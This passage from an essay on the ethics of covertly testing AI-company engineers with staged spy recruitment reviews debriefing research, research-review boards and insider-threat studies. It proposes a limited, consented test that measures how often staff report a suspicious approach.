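The evidence on distress is more discouraging. In six experiments, Miketta and Friese (2019, *Debriefed but still troubled?*) gave students false feedback that they were unintelligent, or unattractive and unlikeable. Miketta's thesis describes an earlier version with five of the experiments.

In the first, some students took a supposed intelligence test consisting of very hard word puzzles. They solved about one puzzle in 12 on average, then read that other students typically solved seven. A comparison group tried easier puzzles and received no score. The researchers debriefed half of each group before measuring their mood on a scale from 1 to 5, and the other half afterwards. The analysis covered 89 students:

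| | Hard puzzles and bad feedback | Easy puzzles and no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Mood before the debriefing | 3.29 | 3.86 |
| Mood after the debriefing | 3.29 | 3.88 |

The debriefing made no measurable difference, even though every student confirmed that they understood the test was not real. Later experiments added a spoken debriefing or asked students to write a short essay about a time they had helped someone, but neither fully removed the harm. In Miketta's combined analysis of four experiments, students who had received a written debriefing felt only about 0.22 standard deviations better than those still waiting for one, and 0.55 standard deviations worse than students who had never received the bad feedback.

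The published paper's findings are a little more encouraging. Miketta and Friese found that every kind of debriefing helped to some extent, and that a long personal one worked best. But some emotional effects lasted two weeks or more.

These results warrant some caution. The written debriefing in the first experiment took about 50 seconds to read, so its failure is weak evidence that an hour's conversation would fail too. In three of the five experiments in the thesis, the comparison group had received flattering feedback, so part of the gap may come from that group feeling unusually good. The follow-up questionnaires also asked whether people had liked the study, and someone can dislike a study without having suffered from it.

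*When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* (Miketta and Friese, 2024) reports a similar failure with a different kind of distress. In two experiments, with 85 and 92 students, each student played a computer game of catch with two other players, who did not exist. For some students, the other players stopped throwing them the ball after the first two throws. The debriefing explained that a computer program had controlled the game, but the excluded students' mood remained about 0.65 standard deviations worse than the included students' mood. The debriefing may have helped a little, but the experiments were too small to tell.

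Of the 92 students in the second experiment, only 52 answered a follow-up questionnaire, half of them within about 11 hours and some days later, so this part of the evidence is weaker. Those who had been excluded in the game still felt worse about it. Earlier research had found that exclusion can hurt even people who know in advance that they are playing against a computer, which may explain why learning the truth afterwards did so little.

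At Step 5, learning that the threat was false would show the engineer that there was no danger, but the engineer might still have trouble sleeping. Miketta also studied people who watched film clips of extreme violence or accidents and then discussed the experience with the experimenter. Their stress symptoms fell sharply over three weeks but did not disappear completely. These participants had not been deceived, so there was no false belief for the debriefing to correct, and any lasting distress came from the experience itself.

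### What can the debriefer honestly say?

Holmes is usually described as recommending two ways to ease distress about one's own conduct: attributing the behaviour to the situation, or pointing out that many other people did the same. Both could help an engineer at Step 4. The burglary experiment gives the debriefer a true example of the first, since the promise of immunity greatly affected who agreed. But the second works only if other people did accept. If this engineer was the only one, the debriefer can't truthfully offer that comfort, and hearing the number of acceptances would make the distress worse.

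Cathy McFarland and colleagues tested a third way when they repeated the suicide-note experiment in 2007. They told people that the score was false and that the test itself was invalid. This worked better than the standard debriefing, perhaps because people stopped wondering what their real score was.

An employer could say something similar to an engineer, because accepting a staged offer is poor evidence that someone would sell real secrets. But it can say this honestly only if it also treats the result as poor evidence. If it tells the engineer the test proves very little and then takes away their access because of the result, it has deceived them again.

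Researchers disagree about how much an apology can repair. *Debriefing and accountability in deceptive research* (2008) treats debriefing, including an apology, as a way for researchers to answer for the wrong of deceiving people. Um replies that a planned apology is insincere, because the researchers decided to deceive people anyway and would do it again. Um also argues that paying people extra because they were deceived can be insulting.

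Um is right that an apology can't make up for the missing consent, but an engineer would probably prefer one to a cheerful message about security awareness. The company could make the apology more convincing by letting the engineer decline future tests. It should also let them keep any fee for the work in Step 2.

### Three engineers

Suppose a consultant makes the same approach to three engineers. One turns the consultant down and tells nobody, one reports the approach to the security team, and one goes along with it. The outside body that ran the test and holds the names should debrief all three, because a manager who did so would learn who took part.

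The engineer who refused may think that a spy knows their name and might come back. The debriefer should tell them that the consultant was a tester and that they were right to refuse. The debriefer should mention that the company would also have liked a report, but only as advice for next time. If the approach ended at Step 1, waiting a week or two to debrief would probably do little harm. Someone who has refused to sell secrets or faced a threat should learn the truth the same day.

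An engineer who reports a simulated recruitment attempt has done everything the company wanted, and may be annoyed to learn that the work was for nothing. The security team can thank the engineer at once and promise an answer by a certain date, but it should not pretend to be investigating. Meanwhile, other security staff could spend hours on the report or pass it to the police, so one senior person should know that tests are under way and be able to ask the outside body whether a report concerns one. That person does not need the list of everyone tested.

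An engineer who went along with the approach needs the most care. Singleton and Straits say that debriefing in a case like the burglary experiment must be immediate and thorough. At Step 3 or 4, the outside body should have someone ready to meet the engineer privately as soon as the approach ends. The debriefer should first tell the engineer that there was no real buyer and that no spy has the information, then explain who knows what the engineer did and what will happen to the record.

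The burglary researchers encouraged people to talk about their feelings. That could be risky for an engineer whose answers might become evidence. If the company has announced any limit on confidentiality, the debriefer should repeat it before asking how the engineer feels, and say that answering is optional. The debriefer should not take notes about the offence.

One conversation may not be enough, given how long the effects lasted in the experiments. The outside body should offer to speak to the engineer again after a few days and after a few weeks. It should also give the engineer contact details for a psychologist who does not report to the employer, as Miketta and Friese did for their students. The debriefer's manner also matters, since Boynton and colleagues found that unprofessional conduct upset people more than false feedback did.

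### Withdrawing the data

All three engineers should be able to have their results deleted without giving a reason. Erasmus University Rotterdam's (2023) template offers this and assures people that their payment does not depend on their choice. An engineer would need a similar assurance about their job. Some people do withdraw their consent after a debriefing, as did nine of the 389 students who finished both parts of Greenspan and Loftus's first study.

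Withdrawals could distort the results of a security test more than those of a memory study, because the people who gave something away have the most reason to withdraw. Suppose the outside body approaches 200 engineers and 10 give away something they shouldn't, a rate of 5%. If six of those 10 withdraw and nobody else does, the rate falls to four in 194, or about 2%. The outside body could report the number of withdrawals alongside the result, so that the company doesn't rely too heavily on the rate. If the team is very small, it should publish neither figure.

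The outside body must offer withdrawal before it sends the company any totals, and it must explain what deletion does not cover. Withdrawing from the study does not delete an engineer's report to the security team, which is an ordinary company record, or end a case already passed to an independent lawyer. Um points out that withdrawing data does not restore the chance to refuse to take part.

### Should the company delay the explanation?

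Debriefing the first engineer may reveal the test to everybody else, because colleagues will talk about something this strange. The psychologists' standard lets researchers wait until data collection ends. In a programme that approaches a few engineers each month, that could take a year.

Athabasca University's *Principle H* quotes an earlier version of the psychologists' rules, from 1982. That version allowed researchers to delay or withhold the explanation for scientific or humane reasons, but gave them a special responsibility to monitor the research and make sure it had no damaging consequences. The outside body would find this difficult because, although it can read an engineer's messages to the false consultant, asking about effects such as poor sleep would give the test away.

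A board would have to choose among several imperfect answers:

| Answer | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Tell each engineer at once and ask them to keep it secret | Some will talk anyway, and others will have nobody at work to turn to |
| Approach everyone within two weeks, then tell them all on the same day | Some wait two weeks, and a burst of similar messages is easier to spot |
| Wait until a year-long programme ends | Some worry for months, and nobody can check on them |
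| Tell each engineer at once and let the news spread | Later results show only how staff behave when they know about the tests |

The second answer seems best for Step 1. The engineers have little to worry about after a single message, and two weeks is short enough for most people to forgive. The fourth answer is better than it looks if the company has already announced that it runs tests, because the company needs to measure staff who are expecting them.

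Researchers often ask participants to keep a study secret. The Erasmus template urges people not to discuss the study with anyone who might take part later. But the same request from an employer sounds like an order, and labour law in many places protects employees who discuss their working conditions. The company should ask people only to keep the details private for a week or two, and should tell them they are free to talk to family, a doctor or a lawyer.

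No board should accept a delay at Step 4 or 5, because an engineer who believes a foreign agent is threatening them might leave home, call the police or warn relatives abroad. The outside body should also end the delay at any step if an engineer seems frightened or is about to act on the false story in a way that could harm them.

### When staff take a real spy for a test

Like an announcement, a debriefing can lead engineers to dismiss a real spy's message as another test. An engineer might even play along for fun, thinking the spy is a colleague from security.

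If staff report every approach, fewer real ones will go unnoticed, but the security team will have to read many reports of harmless messages. The team could also confirm within a day whether an approach was a test, which would stop people guessing. But each confirmation would reveal something about the current tests to anyone told by the person who reported the approach.

Some staff might play along with a real approach because they assume it is a test. To reduce this risk, the company could promise that no test will include a threat or an offer to buy secrets. Staff would then have a clear rule to treat either one as real. To make that promise, the company would have to give up Steps 4 and 5, so it could not see who accepts a bribe.

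Debriefing can also be useful training. *Debriefing in Deceptive Research* describes a longer procedure that teaches people to recognize and deal with the kind of deception they experienced, so that they leave with something of value. An engineer who has just seen an ordinary consulting job turn into a request for information may remember the lesson better than one from a slide presentation. The debriefer should offer this lesson once the engineer has calmed down, and not use it to excuse the deception.

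### When might silence be kinder?

Some people may be better off not knowing, such as an engineer who revealed a trivial detail at Step 3 and never noticed. The University of Pittsburgh allows its board to judge a debriefing inappropriate when telling people the truth would expose them to unreasonable harm with no offsetting benefit. Radford University says that debriefing may be inappropriate if it could do more harm than the deception.

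In 2013 Sommers and Miller examined the usual reasons for not debriefing people and proposed a much narrower exception. They concluded that researchers may skip debriefing only if it is impracticable, the deception is innocuous, and no reasonable person would object to having been involved.

A single message at Step 1 might be innocuous, but some reasonable engineers would object to secret testing by their employer. Debriefing is also practicable, because the outside body has a list of everyone it approached, whereas researchers who send a single message to thousands of strangers online may have no reliable way to reach them again. The employer therefore fails to meet at least one of the conditions at every step.

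There is also little evidence that an ordinary debriefing does harm. *How Should Debriefing Be Undertaken in Web-Based Studies?* raises the concern that people might be upset to learn that researchers had infringed their right to informed consent, but reports no sign of harm in its trial. However, the trial exposed people to no other risk, and some never read the explanation. It offers some reassurance about Step 1, but very little about telling an engineer that they failed a test of loyalty.

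Silence could be much crueller to someone who knowingly went along. An engineer who agreed to sell secrets might spend years expecting the buyer to return or the police to arrive. The case for silence is strongest for people who never noticed anything unusual, and the company could let them choose whether to find out. After each round, it could tell all staff that it had staged some approaches and that they could ask the outside body in confidence whether they had received one. This would worry some people who were never tested, and a board might still insist on telling everyone individually.

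An employer is badly placed to decide that silence is kinder, because silence lets it reuse the cover story and avoid complaints, lawsuits and bad publicity. Researchers have faced similar temptations. According to Miketta, one scholar argued in 1983 against debriefing people who had taken part involuntarily, when the explanation might reflect badly on the researcher, or when the researcher needed more unsuspecting participants. A company running covert tests could give all of these reasons, none of which concerns the engineer's welfare.

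The Pittsburgh guidance leaves the decision to a board, which has no stake in the company's reputation. A company that wants to use the exception should give the final say to someone equally independent, and should never act on an engineer's result without first telling them about the test. Otherwise, it could move the engineer to a less sensitive project for a reason they don't know and so can't challenge. If the company expects beforehand that the truth will be too painful to tell, it should not run the test.

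## What would a test that met the standards look like, and what could it show?

A test that met the standards would consist of one or two messages from an invented firm to engineers who had agreed to take part, and would end before anyone asked for a secret. It could show how many engineers report a suspicious stranger, and how quickly, but not who would turn down a large bribe or stand up to a threat.

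### A verdict on each step

These verdicts apply to a test that the company wants to run covertly and that a board judges by the Common Rule's conditions for waiving consent and the American Psychological Association's standard on deception.

| Step | Verdict | What decides it | Where reasonable boards could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: contact | Approvable | Minimal risk: most people get similar messages | Whether staff must first hear that the company stages false approaches |
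| 2: harmless paid work | Approvable if changed | Necessity: the company can measure caution without a fee or weeks of work | Whether one paid task of an hour or two is acceptable |
| 3: request for non-public information | Approvable if changed | Minimal risk: an engineer who answers could lose their job | Whether to allow one trivial question if the company never learns who answered |
| 4: offer to buy secrets | Not approvable | Minimal risk: no benefit to the company can make up for exceeding it | Whether engineers could agree in advance to this specific offer |
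| 5: threat | Not approvable | Severe emotional distress, which psychologists may not hide from people in advance | Hardly anywhere |

Step 1 is the easy case. A board that compared it to a mystery-shopping call might not ask for any notice. A stricter board would reply that the company loses little by giving notice, since a general warning often barely changes the results.

The company would have to cut most of Step 2 to make it acceptable. The false consultant could ask whether the engineer would consider a short piece of work, and stop once the engineer answered. Commissioning and paying for a report would reveal little more about the engineer's caution.

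Boards would probably disagree most about Step 3. One trivial question in a first message is much like the calls in which researchers asked English doctors' practices about their paperwork. But researchers can't easily tell in advance which details are trivial, because a spy can piece together many small ones. An engineer who answers also sends real unpublished information to an outside mailbox, so the test itself causes a small leak. Leaving Step 3 out seems better, even if some boards would allow it.

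A lenient board might approve Step 4 if the engineers had fully consented to such an offer in advance, although the ECB's framework for testing banks tells firms to forbid bribing or threatening staff. The board would also have to believe the result would be worth having, and a test of a few hundred engineers gives it little reason to believe that.

### The redesigned test

A company that accepted these verdicts could proceed in this order:

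1. An independent board reviews the written plan, including the exact messages and the debriefing. Nobody contacts an engineer until the board approves, and any change to the script goes back to it.
2. The company tells all staff that it may stage false approaches during the next year, and that none will involve money, threats or a request for secrets. An outside body then asks the engineers, in confidence, whether they agree to take part.
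3. The outside body lists everyone with the relevant access, whatever their rank or country of birth, and draws names at random from those who agreed. It approaches nobody more than once a year.
4. An invented consultancy sends a message expressing interest in the engineer's field. If the engineer replies, a second message asks whether they would consider a short piece of work using public material. The script ends there, whatever the answer. The tester offers no fee, does not claim to know a colleague, and uses nothing about the engineer's family, finances, health or immigration status.
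5. The tester stops early if the engineer refuses, reports the message, seems frightened or asks whether this is a test. The board can halt the whole programme if anyone comes to harm or if the test gets in the way of a real investigation.
6. The outside body finishes all the approaches within two weeks and debriefs everyone on the same day, or immediately if someone is frightened. Engineers can then withdraw their results.
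7. The company receives only totals: how many engineers the outside body approached, how many reported the message and how long they took. It gets no figures for a group so small that managers could guess who did what.

The stop rule also satisfies the Belmont Report's requirement to answer direct questions truthfully. If an engineer asks whether the consultancy is a test, they get an honest answer through a company number they already know, and the approach ends.

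An engineer might also send the false consultant something confidential that nobody asked for. The tester should not reply or encourage more. The outside body should secure or delete the message, then follow whatever limit on confidentiality the company announced beforehand.

The company has to accept that some engineers will decline. If the group is large enough, the outside body can report what share declined, so that nobody mistakes results from those who agreed for results from the whole staff.

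### Could a commercial board review it?

A company outside the Common Rule can choose its own reviewer, so it can choose a lenient one. The obvious candidate is a commercial IRB, a business that reviews other organisations' studies for a fee. The US Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports that the share of certain drug research reviewed by independent boards rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. A commercial board might take a week to review a drug trial that would take a university or hospital a month or more.

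In 2008 and 2009 the office's investigators ran their own covert test of some of these boards. They invented a medical-device company, an unproven surgical device and a researcher with forged credentials, then sent a study plan to three commercial boards. Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that one board approved the plan unanimously after minor edits, and that its members thought it "probably very safe". A member of another board called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

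The investigators had picked boards whose initial paperwork looked less demanding, so one in three is not a fair estimate for commercial boards in general. But a company looking for an easy reviewer would probably choose the same way.

Ownership can create a further conflict of interest. The New York Times investigation *How private equity oversees the ethics of drug research* (2025) reported that the drugmaker Novo Nordisk hired the review company WCG for at least 46 trials after Novo's parent company bought a stake in WCG. Novo had used WCG for 17 trials in the roughly seven years before. The increase does not prove that WCG's reviews were weak, and WCG has denied having a conflict of interest. Former employees of Advarra, WCG's main competitor, described quotas for processing consent forms, but Advarra denies imposing them.

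Regulators would be unlikely to notice a careless review. The United States has about 2,300 boards, and GAO found that HHS's research-protection office aimed to do only three or four routine inspections a year, while the Food and Drug Administration averaged 133. Neither agency had assessed how well the boards' reviews protect people. Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, a policy brief from an American philanthropy, argues that a board could pass an inspection while approving studies that put people at unreasonable risk.

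A good commercial board would still be better than no review, and it would know the rules on deception. But the company would be its client, and engineers might reasonably wonder how often it rejects a client's study.

### Review inside the company

Some technology companies review their own research. Facebook strengthened its process after an outcry in 2014 over an experiment that changed what nearly 700,000 users saw to find out whether this affected their moods. According to *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016), an employee first proposes a project to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics. The lead can quickly approve routine work, such as testing the size of a button. Projects on sensitive topics or particular groups of people go to five experts in research, ethics, law and policy, who can ask outsiders for advice. These projects begin only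 if all five agree that the benefits are clear and that the possible harms have been dealt with.

Requiring unanimity is a safeguard because one doubtful member can stop a project. But Benton's *Facebook Offers Details on How It Handles Research* (2016) reports that the five members were Facebook employees and that the company would not name them. Jackman does not say how many projects they refused or changed, so it is hard to tell how well the process worked.

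Microsoft's arrangement looks more like a university's. The company formed an ethics programme for its academic research in 2013, and its board has been registered with HHS since 2017, according to Microsoft Research's *Ethics Review Program & IRB*. *Disrupting IRB* (Tsai, 2015), an account of how Microsoft built the system, describes the aim as suiting the needs of web researchers. Registration alone is little evidence of a board's quality, since government investigators were able to register a board that consisted of false names and a mailbox in 2009.

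Neither company designed its process for security tests of staff. A security department could say that its staged approach is not research and never submit it for review, so an AI company's rule would have to cover any deception of employees, whatever the department calls it.

The law professor Ryan Calo made a more general proposal in *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), a year before the Facebook controversy. He suggested that each company doing large-scale research on consumers set up a small committee of employees with varied training, such as law and engineering. The committee would follow principles and bylaws set in advance. It could quickly approve projects clearly meant to benefit consumers and look harder at the others, such as a study of how many advertisements cinema audiences will sit through before they demand a refund.

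Calo thinks full academic review would not suit companies, which have to move fast and protect trade secrets, and admits that companies could game the committees. Speed is a weak reason for lighter review of a recruitment test, because a company can plan one months ahead. A committee of employees is also less suited to reviewing research on employees than research on customers. Its members would judge a test of their colleagues, requested by executives who decide the members' pay, and some members might be due to be tested themselves.

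A reviewer that depends on the organisation it reviews is sometimes called a captive reviewer. All of these bodies risk becoming one, since even an outside expert may want the company to renew their contract. The company could reduce the risk by appointing a board with a majority of outsiders, whose members serve fixed terms and get the same pay whatever they decide. At least one member should be able to speak for the staff, perhaps a former engineer from another developer. The company should also have to disclose any earlier refusal by another board and publish how many plans its own board has rejected or changed.

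Outside members would learn details that the company wants to keep private. A confidentiality agreement with four or five people should be enough, since the company already trusts outside lawyers and auditors with more damaging information.

### What could a test of 200 engineers show?

A board also has to ask whether the result would be useful. As Rhodes and Miller's argument implies, a test cannot justify the risk to the people it deceives if the company would learn almost nothing from it.

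Suppose a company ignores the verdict on Step 4 and offers to buy secrets from 200 engineers, and all of them refuse. If the true rate of acceptance is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1.5%. So the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1.5%.

A shortcut for getting this limit is to divide three by the number of people tested, which statisticians call the rule of three. Medical researchers use it when nobody in a trial had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and cautions that seeing no harm does not prove a treatment harmless. The rule also works for subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If only 50 of the 200 engineers can copy the weights, the limit for those 50 is 6%.

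To show that fewer than one engineer in 1,000 would accept, the company would need to test 3,000 engineers and have all of them refuse. That is probably many more people than any AI company allows to access its weights.

Now suppose that three of the 200 accept. The observed rate is 1.5%, but true rates from roughly 0.3% to 4.3% are reasonably compatible with that result (the 95% range). Even if nobody had accepted the year before, the company could not conclude that its staff had become less loyal, because when three people accept over two rounds of equal size, all three fall in the same round by chance about a quarter of the time.

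These ranges account only for chance, not for how the offer was staged or why people accepted it. A company that tested everyone with access, instead of a sample, would know exactly how many had accepted, but not how the same people would respond to another buyer on another day.

A test of the same 200 engineers can show much more about reporting, because reporting is common enough to measure. If 120 of them report the false consultancy, the rate is 60%, with a range of about 53% to 67%. Suppose 100 of the engineers had taken a new training course and 70 of them reported the message, compared with 50 of the other 100. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a range of about 7 to 33, so the course probably helps. The company would need about 2,300 engineers in each group to have a good chance of detecting that a course had halved the acceptance of bribes from 2% to 1%.

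Very small teams are a problem for the redesigned test too. If eight engineers in a team of 12 reported the message, the range for the true reporting rate would be about 35% to 90%, and the outside body should not release the figure anyway.

Even so, a reporting rate would be more than some security departments have now. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, guidance from an industry body for AI developers, tells firms to set up programmes for detecting insider threats, but these can be hard to evaluate. INSA's *Measuring the Effectiveness of Insider Threat Programs*, from a US intelligence and security association, includes a comment that there is no way to measure results, and that training is "hopefully" reminding people to report but no reports have come in. The lack of reports could mean that no spy has contacted staff, or that staff don't report it when one does.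 A staged approach would help show which, because the outside body knows how many messages it sent.

### What the redesign cannot measure

The redesigned test measures reporting and early caution. An engineer who reports every unknown consultancy might still sell secrets to a trusted friend for enough money, while another might delete a consultancy's messages as junk and never betray anyone. Nobody seems to know how closely reporting is related to willingness to betray an employer. Even an engineer already working for a spy would have a reason to report the fake consultancy, because doing so would make the engineer look careful.

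The company should not use the reporting rate as a measure of loyalty. At the debriefing, the outside body can ask engineers who did nothing why they didn't report the message. If most of them took it for junk, the reporting rate depended more on the message than on their loyalty.

Early caution is still worth measuring. If the first engineer contacted by a fake consultancy reports it that day, the security team can warn the others before the buyer makes anyone an offer.

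### Provoking insiders: the SCITE programme

From March 2016 to December 2019, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), paid for research on provoking insiders into revealing themselves. The programme was called Scientific Advances to Continuous Insider Threat Evaluation (SCITE). FAS (2015), written when IARPA invited proposals, noted that known insiders shared no simple profile. The convicted spy Aldrich Ames and Edward Snowden, who leaked National Security Agency documents, had apparently both passed polygraph tests.

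Part of SCITE looked for "active indicators", which IARPA's *SCITE* (2021) describes as information sent to the workforce that might get a distinctive response from someone disloyal. For example, an employer could email everyone that it is about to check all hard drives, then look at who suddenly deletes a lot of files.

Unlike Step 4, such an email does not invite anyone to do wrong. If the employer really does check the drives, the email does not deceive anyone either. It could still cast suspicion on people who only wanted to delete holiday photos or a job application.

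*Eye Tracking the Insider Threat* (2019) describes eight studies in which a University of Central Florida team tried active indicators. Participants did simulated work in a bank or a military intelligence unit while a camera tracked their eyes. Some played insiders, whose tasks included opening forbidden files and passing data to an accomplice. Others did matching tasks for legitimate reasons. The researchers told participants that detected insiders would face severe penalties.

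In one analysis, the researchers flagged people whose gaze rested on parts of the screen for longer than 230 milliseconds on average after an alert. This caught 46% of the insiders and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. If the method worked equally well on 10,000 real staff, ten of them disloyal, it would flag about five of the ten and about 900 loyal people. The researchers say that false positives are inevitable when insiders are so rare, and suggest using the method only to choose whom to look at more closely.

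These studies differ greatly from real betrayal. The "insiders" were instructed to play an American agent inside a Swiss bank or a Russian intelligence unit. Playing a loyal agent of one's own government is almost the opposite of betraying one's employer. The researchers also admit that a laboratory may not reproduce the stress a real insider would feel.

IARPA says that a trusted agent of the US government and a commercial organisation both used the programme's methods, but it gives no accuracy figures. There is no good public evidence that the responses predicted anyone's real conduct. In the Florida studies, the researchers decided who would be disloyal instead of tempting anyone, so the results can't show whether an engineer at an AI company who accepts a staged offer would accept a real one.

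### Announced exercises

Other researchers have openly asked employees to act as thieves. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, recruited 61 of its own staff for an experiment described in *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* (Caputo, Stephens and colleagues, 2009). Each received a monitored laptop and had up to ten hours over a week to gather information. The researchers asked some to imagine that they had accepted a better-paid job that required them to bring inside information about a sensitive contract. They asked the others to imagine researching a topic for an important team at work.

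The pretend thieves collected an average of 375 megabytes, compared with 69 for the others, who spent more time organising what they found. The experiment involved some deception, because the researchers said they were testing software against keystroke logging. But everyone agreed to the monitoring, knew which role they were playing, and received a debriefing.

MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes a 2021 study in which 150 employees searched a live network for sensitive internal information and sent it out while trying not to get caught. Some were told to imagine the information was for a government customer, and others that it was for a competitor. The researchers found that software for spotting unusual activity or blocking leaks did not help detect the insiders.

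Announced exercises can therefore continue right up to the theft without anyone learning that they would betray their employer. They show how people steal when told to, but not whether they would choose to. An AI company could use them for the steps it cannot ethically stage in secret. Volunteers could rehearse what to say and whom to call if somebody offers them money or threatens a relative. Rehearsing this could still upset people, so they should be able to stop at any time.

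### Do the limits make the test useless against a state?

People who want tougher tests have a serious objection. Two polite messages about consulting work reveal almost nothing about how an engineer would respond to a state's intelligence service, which can cultivate the engineer for a year, pay more than the engineer will ever earn, or threaten the engineer's parents. The service can also study the company's announced tests and avoid anything that resembles them. A high reporting rate might therefore reassure executives who ought to be worried. *Attackers Don’t Follow Your Rules*, by the security firm Mandiant, argues for realistic testing.

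The high stakes strengthen the case for such a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project that aims at a security standard that could withstand the most capable states, including their use of insiders. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* likewise includes personnel security in a proposed national programme to protect AI systems. If stolen weights could endanger very large numbers of people, giving a few engineers some bad weeks may seem a small harm by comparison.

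The reply is right about what the redesigned test cannot measure, but a covert bribe would not measure it either, which makes the reply much less convincing as an argument for Steps 4 and 5. No employer is likely to spend a year and a fortune on each false approach, and a smaller effort would test resistance to a weaker spy. A refusal would show that one engineer turned down one offer, and even 200 refusals would not rule out several people who would accept. A simulated threat would do serious harm and have the same weakness, since an engineer who resisted it might give in to the next one.

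A company facing a state adversary would do better to assume that somebody will eventually give in, and to test what happens then. It can do this without recruiting anyone. MCSI's *Designing Threat Emulation Scenarios* (2022), from a security-training company, notes that advanced attackers blackmail or otherwise compel employees to give them inside information, so giving a red team the same knowledge and access from the start can be realistic. The company could give testers an ordinary engineer's account and see how close they get to copying the weights before someone stops them.

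That test would directly measure the damage one recruited engineer could do, and it would deceive only the security staff whose job is to catch intruders. It would not show how many engineers a state could recruit at once. Even if copying the weights requires two people's approval, a spy could still get a copy by recruiting both, and no ethical test can measure how likely that is.
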